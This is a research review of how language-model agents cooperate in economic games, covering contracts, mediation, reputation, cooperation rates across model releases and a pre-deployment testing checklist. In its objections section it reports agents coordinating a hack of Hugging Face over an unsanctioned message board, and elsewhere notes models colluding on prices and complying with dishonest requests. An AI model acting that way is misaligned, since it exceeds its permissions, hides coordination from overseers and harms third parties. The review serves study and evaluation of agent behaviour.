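It is also unclear whether trained cooperation would survive further training for other abilities. Tennant and colleagues showed that a moral reward can undo selfish training, and selfish training can presumably undo moral training too. In Piche and colleagues' first experiment, reinforcement learning removed cooperative habits that a model had when training began. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary later training made cooperation more fragile as histories grew. Training on economics problems moved another model towards equilibrium play. Tewolde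 and colleagues warn that simple ways of making models more prosocial may not hold up against real incentives and growing capabilities.

To test directly whether cooperative training lasts, researchers could train two copies of a reasoning model on mathematics after training only one of them to cooperate. They would measure both copies' cooperation at several points during the mathematics training, with reasoning on and off, against partners who reciprocate and partners who always defect. If the cooperatively trained copy's advantage shrinks as its mathematics improves, developers would have to repeat the cooperative training after each round of capability training, or do both at once.

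## Restoring cooperation by changing the rules

Prompting and training are ways to get a model to cooperate when defecting would earn it more points. The alternative is to change the rules of the game so that cooperating earns more. The operator of a marketplace or software platform can do this without access to the models that use it, and it should work even on a model that only tries to maximize its own score.

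In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared several such changes, which they call cooperation mechanisms. They require a mechanism to leave every original action available and create no extra points. Talking before the game doesn't count as a mechanism, because a player who has promised to cooperate still earns more by defecting.

### Four mechanisms

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another.
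- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners, which can show whether a past defection was exploitation or a justified punishment.
- **Mediation.** Players may hand their move to a third party whose plan is public. The mediator counts how many players delegated and plays the same action for all of them.
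- **Contracts.** Players agree beforehand on payments tied to each action. Whatever one player receives, the others pay.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted for every design they approved of, and the one with the most approvals applied. A contract took effect only if everybody signed it.

Suppose both players in the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. The table shows what one player earns.

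| The player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating without the contract and 1 point less with it, so the contract makes cooperation the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect. When both players cooperate, their payments cancel out and each still earns 2 points.

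A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. When the partner delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. When the partner stays out, the mediator defects on the delegating player's behalf, as a selfish player would have done anyway. If the mediator instead cooperated for anyone who delegated, a player could earn 3 by staying out and defecting against a partner who delegated.

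Tewolde and colleagues prove that the mechanisms can work in any game where some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium. Under mediation or contracts, the players can earn the better payoffs in an equilibrium of the new game. The same holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough. These equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning no player would want to abandon the plan at any point, even after somebody has deviated.

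However, under all four mechanisms it is still an equilibrium for everybody to defect and refuse any contract. The theorem's proof for repetition and reputation also assumes that players see the whole history. For a limited history like the one in the experiments, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, and such an equilibrium may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

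### How much cooperation each mechanism restored

The models were the same as in the one-shot baseline, where nearly all of them defected: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played the same four dilemmas in every combination of models, but with a mechanism added. The table shows their average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The figures for single games are calculated from the paper's average payoffs.

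| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
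| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues identify contracts and mediation as the most effective. Contracts lead mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games the two are within 0.05 of each other, and in the trust game repetition beats both.

Gemini 3 Flash could take advantage of repetition, mediation and contracts without a reasoning stage. Under repetition it scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. The corresponding scores were 0.87 and 0.85 under mediation, and 1.06 and 1.14 under contracts. A score above 1 means that the model received a higher payoff than full cooperation would have given it, at the other players' expense.

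#### What happens when people switch to better models

The averages above assume that all six models are equally common. In practice, people might drop a model that earns little and adopt one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which more successful types grow in number. At each step,

new share = old share × e^(0.1 × payoff), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

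If two equally common models earn 2 points and 1 point, the higher earner makes up 52.5% of the population after one step. If their payoffs stayed the same, it would make up 73% after 10 steps and over 99% after 50. But each model's payoff depends on which models remain, so the simulation recalculates payoffs at each of its 1,000 steps.

Without a mechanism, this process lowers the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, and GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, earns the least and dies out. With a mechanism, the average score rises to 0.99 under repetition and to almost 1 under mediation and contracts. Competition removes the models that use the mechanism badly, and the survivors cooperate with one another. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation, where partners change every round.

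These figures describe the models that survive, and no model learns during the simulation. Against the final population under mediation, GPT-4o would still score only 0.25. Tewolde and colleagues calculated the dynamics from payoffs they had already measured, with three games for most match-ups. A model that was lucky in those games has the same advantage at all 1,000 steps, so the wrong model may win the simulation even if the rise in cooperation is real.

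### Why equally sound mechanisms differ in practice

In theory, every mechanism can sustain full cooperation in all four dilemmas. If a partner punishes a defection forever, cooperating in the repeated trust game earns more than defecting when the chance of another round is above about 0.63. The threshold is lower in the other three games. The actual chance was 0.8, yet repetition recovered only a third of the possible gain in the public goods game.

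One reason is that repetition rewards cooperation only if the others reciprocate, so a player has to trust them before seeing any evidence that they will. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. A contract removes the need for trust if it makes cooperating at least as profitable as defecting whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts did this, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time, which may be why contracts have no advantage there.

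Contracts and mediation also need only one player to find a good design, whereas in a repeated game every player has to work out a good strategy and stick to it. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

Reputation adds a further difficulty because each player has to interpret a stranger's record. Worries about the other player's intentions appeared in 58% of the models' explanations. When a partner had just defected, the models defected at least 80% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Fuller records lowered scores further, although the theorem relies on them.

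The models also responded to the chance of future rounds in the wrong direction, since a higher chance should make a good reputation more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma with partners' records only, the average payoff was 1.54 points when another round had a 70% chance, 1.41 at 80% and 1.32 at 90%.

#### Models that fail to use the rules

GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.87. As in the one-shot games, GPT-4o sometimes chose partly at random even when it had identified the dominant choice. Qwen3-30B also delegated inconsistently and scored 0.58.

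Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had fully cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues call Claude "overly nice" in such cases. Claude's average is very uncertain (a standard error of 0.62), but a contract can move points from one signer to another, so signing one isn't always safe.

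In the stag hunt, where the difficulty is confidence in the partner, the ranking of mechanisms changes. Full cooperation pays 5 points.

| Mechanism | All six models | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.56 |
| Contracts | 4.33 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Mediation | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.81 |
| Repetition | 4.79 | 4.38 | 4.94 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.93 |

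Contracts hardly helped GPT-4o and didn't help Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. Reputation worked best, probably because a record of hunting the stag reassures a partner. Players in a stag hunt have no incentive to exploit a cooperator, so a contract has no such incentive to remove.

Changing the rules works only if a model responds to the new payoffs instead of repeating what it has learned about the old game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with twelve open models. In one version of the ultimatum game, the responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so it should have refused anything lower and accepted anything higher. Only one model, the only one with reasoning training, set its threshold at 40. Two others moved their thresholds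 part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. This hints that reasoning could make rule changes more effective, but the evidence comes from a single reasoning model that completed only part of the planned runs.

*CoopEval* provides little evidence about particular pairs of models because it runs only three games per match-up. A pair that cooperates in 80% of its games would cooperate in all three only about half the time. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on averages over more than 50,000 decisions. These averages are good evidence that mechanisms help and that reputation helps least in these dilemmas, but weaker evidence for the ranking of mediation and contracts, which depends on one game.

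### Tests outside simple games

The idea of contracts between artificial agents predates language-model agents. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), agents that could make contracts did better than agents trained separately. Two 2026 studies test contracts on language models in settings where cooperating takes several steps, and contracts do less well in one of them.

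*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market with 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and gained points only by consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could cheat in any trade by taking the goods and delivering nothing. The prompt told the agents to care only about their own points and to reason step by step. After round 50, the researchers added "trolls", simple programs that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average points an honest agent accumulated.

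| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Paid complaints to a judge | 206 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | 189 | 685 |

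Contracts did worse than messages alone. An agent had to propose a contract, wait for a signature and then deliver, and many proposals expired or were refused. Agents also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, although the trolls may have committed some of these breaches. These contracts let agents choose whether to deliver, with a fixed 6-point penalty for not delivering, whereas those in *CoopEval* changed the payoffs automatically.

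Ng and Shen say paid punishment failed because of free-riding, with each agent leaving the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as with messages alone, but it earned 40% less even before the trolls arrived. Agents must have spent points on punishment, lost points to it or traded less because of it. They may also have punished the wrong agents, as in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, where higher contributors were punished more.

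Each condition ran only once, and results seem to vary a lot between runs. In a later test with the mediator, Ng and Shen replaced the simple trolls with language models told to sabotage the market, and honest agents earned 14% more. Given a difference that large, the 7% shortfall for contracts is too small to interpret. The mediator's 29% lead over messages alone and the 43% loss under paid punishment are more convincing.

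Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied how the form of a contract affects cooperation. Two copies of a model moved across a coloured board, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each player had mostly one colour, so on many boards the players had to pay for some of each other's moves. Without contracts, they could break their promises to pay later, and the six models did so 32% of the time on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

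When the players negotiated a contract that a program enforced, their joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, a contract written in ordinary language and interpreted by another model at each move was worse than no contract. With the ordinary-language contract, both players reached the goal in 46% of games on these boards, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the program-enforced one. The ordinary-language contract usually didn't cover every square the players needed, but they often cited it as a reason not to trade further.

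Most models played each board only once, and always against a copy of themselves. Neither study compared a model with reasoning on and off, so both test whether rules work on language-model agents in general.

### What each mechanism requires

| Mechanism | What has to be in place | Where it might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same agents meet again, recognise each other and don't know which meeting is last | A long-term relationship between two companies' agents |
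| Reputation | Identities that last, and an accurate record that everyone can see | A marketplace with reviews |
| Mediation | A third party that all players trust and that can act for them | An escrow service that releases goods and payment together |
| Contracts | Actions that an outsider can verify, something to pay with, and enforcement | A platform that holds deposits, or a court |

Software agents are harder to identify over time than people. Wyse and colleagues point out that owners can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may not have the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs. An agent that has cheated could come back under a new name with a clean record. A platform can prevent this by attaching the record to the owner, or by asking newcomers for a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

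Contracts fail where nobody can tell whether a player cooperated, as when cooperating means making an honest effort or sharing private information. They also fail where players can't transfer points. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to anyone else. Contracts also need everyone's agreement. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which found that players who can only promise payments one-sidedly don't reach cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

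Mediation requires less of an agent at the moment of choice, because the agent only has to delegate, and it did well in both *CoopEval* and the market. Its weakness is that the mediator needs the power to act for every player who delegates, so a mediator that favours one side or makes mistakes would affect every deal it handles. Neither study tested a mediator with these faults.

None of these mechanisms is available for a single deal between strangers with no common platform and no way to check what either side did, so cooperation there depends on the models' own tendencies. Where a mechanism is available, its designer also has to consider whose cooperation it supports. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude. If sellers' agents sign an enforceable contract to keep prices high, they solve their own social dilemma but make their customers pay more.

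## Judging the risk before deployment

Where no platform sets the rules, how an agent treats others depends on the model behind it. The best-known warning about deploying agents is that more capable models cooperate less.

### The claimed tradeoff

Li and Shirado argue that better reasoning seems to strengthen individual rationality at the expense of collective welfare. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who ran the sanctioning game, also describe a systematic tradeoff between reasoning and cooperation. But Li and Shirado accept that a model could start out greedy and reason its way to cooperation, and they don't claim that AI lacks the ability to cooperate.

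They suggest, without testing the idea, that the cause may be the history of reasoning techniques, some of which came from programs built to beat professional poker players. In poker, one player's gain is another's loss, and reasoning models may have inherited a tendency to treat other games the same way. This explanation doesn't fit well with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it.

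In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain why it would matter if reasoning reduced cooperation, though they don't claim that it does. They describe three ways for groups of agents to fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as in a market.

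If the tradeoff held, upgrading to a better reasoner could cause problems in several settings:

- **Shared resources.** Agents that draw on the same budget or computing time would each take more than their share, or leave the upkeep to others.
- **Negotiation.** Agents acting for different people would miss deals that benefit both sides, because each would expect the other to break its promises.
- **Teams.** Agents with a common goal should have the least trouble, but o3 withheld information from its teammates even though sharing cost nothing.

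Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can come into conflict when their users' interests diverge, even if each is faithful to its own user. They also note that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and that software is easy to copy. If one popular model becomes less cooperative, so do all the agents that run on it.

### Differences between developers and releases

Affonso tested the claim on a wider set of models in April 2026. Across ten cooperation games, the average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in skill. The standard deviation of their scores was 6% of the average in coordination games and 11% in games of strategic depth, so a capability test would not have revealed how differently they cooperate.

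The table shows the cooperation rates (%) of successive releases, oldest first. Models in the same row faced the same kinds of opponents.

| Product line | Earliest | Next | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3 | GPT-4.1: 38.5 | GPT-5: 6.3 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1 | – | GPT-5: 1.5 |
| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1: 53.7 | GPT-5.3: 23.0 | GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3 | Gemini 2.5: 28.5 | Gemini 3: 56.8 |
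| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2 | – | Gemini 3.1: 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69.0 | – | Claude 4.6: 70.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5: 70.4 | – | Claude 4.6: 71.5 |

More capable models do not always cooperate less. Cooperation rates fall in three rows, rise in one, fall and recover in another, and hardly change in the last two. Affonso emphasizes OpenAI's decline and Google's rise, but both descriptions fit the small models better than the large ones. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate was 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's.

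Reasoning doesn't explain the pattern either. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as models without thinking, but OpenAI trained both to reason before they answer, so their very low rates fit the tradeoff. However, de Melo and colleagues count Gemini 3 Flash as a reasoning model too, and it has the highest rate of any Google model in the study.

Affonso concludes that the developer matters more than a model's size, reasoning or generation. The table cited for this gives only averages and ranges for each developer, so it can't show how much each factor explains. In a rough calculation from the published rates, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sorting the same models into three groups at random would account for about 11% on average. The developer seems to matter, but most of the variation is between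 models from the same developer.

Anthropic's lead also comes partly from the study's design. Its Sonnet and Opus models played one game against each fixed strategy, while its smaller Haiku models also played other language models. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's. But Opus cooperated after 92.8% of its opponents' cooperative moves and Haiku after 68.5%, so not all of the gap comes from the opponents.

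For a company that already uses an agent, changes in behavior between releases matter more than the ranking of developers. Affonso gives the example of a firm that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in a purchasing agent. Defection rises from about 50% to 94%, which is less than twice as often, not "33 times more frequently" as Affonso states. The 33 is roughly the ratio between GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate and GPT-5 Nano's. The change is still large, because an agent that cooperated half the time now almost never does.

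The firm might have no warning of such a change. Developers advertise upgrades with capability scores, which would look the same or better. Some also let a model's name point to the newest version, so the agent can change without anyone editing its code. Changing the model may also affect behavior other than cooperation. Affonso cites research on shopping agents in which one fitness tracker received 45% of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 did the buying and 6% when GPT-5.1 did.

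### Choosing an agent as a dilemma of its own

In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of two, a person who replaces a contributing agent with one that keeps its endowment gains half an endowment. The other three people each lose half an endowment, or one and a half in total.

All four people face the same temptation, as in the mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1.

The harm is harder to notice in a larger group. With 100 agents and the same multiplier, a person who switches gains 0.98 endowments, and each of the other 99 loses only 0.02. Nobody loses enough to complain, but together they lose 1.98, about twice what the person who switched gains.

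A company that runs all four agents has good reason to test for defection, because if one defects, the company gains half an endowment through that agent but loses one and a half through the other three. A person who sends a single agent to deal with strangers' agents has no such reason, at least in a single round. The operator of a marketplace is therefore better placed to require a test than the people who use it.

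The temptation to defect is also weaker in a repeated game if the other agents stop contributing after a defection. But if people meet new partners every time and keep whichever agent earns most, selfish agents can spread, as they did when Tewolde and colleagues ran replicator dynamics without a cooperation mechanism. Hammond and colleagues list this selection pressure as one of seven risk factors.

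### Objections

Economic games leave out most of what surrounds a real decision, and small changes to their rules can change the result. In an experiment cited in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, people became less generous in the dictator game once they could take money as well as give it. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not do so at scale. Hammond and colleagues call for research on how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

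This objection is a good reason not to treat a cooperation rate as a forecast. A model that contributes in 20% of games won't necessarily fail to do its share in 80% of real projects. The objection is weaker when games are used to compare two versions of the same agent, because a large change in a simple game is an easy way to notice that something else may have changed too.

A second objection is that the user may want the agent to defect. In a one-shot deal with a stranger, an agent that contributes gives away half of its user's endowment. If the user asked it to maximize their return, keeping the money is correct. A cooperative default may also give little protection against a user who asks for something worse, such as dishonesty. Affonso cites experiments in which language models complied with 79% to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42% for people acting as agents.

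Users often don't say how an agent should treat others, and the agent may then adopt a selfish goal on its own, as GPT-4o did. Defection can also fail to earn the high return a user asked for, as it did for Llama-3-70B in the 50-round dilemma. A tester therefore has to check whether an agent's defection serves the instruction it received.

The third objection is that cooperation can harm people outside the group, as when sellers' agents agree to keep prices high. Affonso cites work in which simple learning programs reached collusive prices without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In such settings, a high cooperation rate is a reason for concern.

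### What people expect of an agent acting for them

The norm study mentioned above asked people how a model should behave when somebody delegates a decision to it. In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half read that a person made the division, and half that a language model did so on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for picking the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own preferences.

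The equal split scored highest in both groups. But in all eight cases where the recipient got £7 or less, participants rated the same division lower when a model made it. The gap was largest, at 0.21, when the model kept £6 and gave £4.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how acceptable it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They found it as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on somebody's behalf as for a person to reject one. They also found it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half if a model had made the offer. The study concludes that people want a delegated model to be neither stingy nor too generous at its user's expense.

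The first half of that conclusion has better support. In the first experiment, where participants rated generous divisions directly, gifts of £8 or more scored about the same from a model as from a person. Nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to handing over the whole £10 when a model did it as when a person did. The case against excessive generosity therefore depends on how people judged rejections, and those judgments may reflect suspicion of the offer.

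These norms suggest that reasoning moved the models Li and Shirado tested toward unpopular divisions. DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 28 points out of 100, close to the £3 division, which participants rated 0.18 lower from a model than from a person. V3 gave an average of 49, close to the equal split.

People may still choose a selfish agent for themselves. In earlier research cited by the study, people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if that saved more lives, but they didn't want to own such a car. The study's participants judged what was appropriate but did not choose an agent. They came from only two rich Western countries. They rated one-shot divisions of money, so the results don't show what people expect in a long negotiation or a team.

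### What to test, in order

1. **Decide whose cooperation is wanted.** If one owner runs all the agents, measure their joint output. If they act for different people, measure each person's payoff separately. If they compete, treat cooperation between them as a possible failure and measure what it costs customers.
2. **Work out what the user's instruction implies.** Check whether a competent agent following it would cooperate, given how often the parties meet and whether they can respond to each other. Then run the agent with the instruction and without it, to see what it does when nobody has stated a goal.
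3. **Test the exact agent.** Use the same model version, prompt, tools and reasoning effort as in deployment. A result for the same model at another effort setting may not carry over.
4. **Play it against partners with fixed behaviour.** Include one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies the agent's last move. Record separately what the agent does after cooperation, after defection and in a known last round. An average would hide a problem like the one Affonso found in Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated after 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 22.2% of their defections. A partner that noticed this could gain by defecting.
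5. **Mix it with the agents it will meet.** These should include other developers' models as well as copies of itself. Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing groups for manipulation, collusion and attempts to override safeguards, which a cooperation rate doesn't measure.
6. **Repeat the comparison in the real task.** Keep the incentives but remove the language of games. If the candidate models rank differently there, go by the task.
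7. **Set a limit and run the test again before every upgrade.** Scores within one model typically vary by about 35 points from game to game in Affonso's data. Detecting a 20-point fall four times out of five then takes about 48 games with each version. At the 15 cents or so that a game with Claude Opus 4.6 cost in that study, this comes to about $7 a version.
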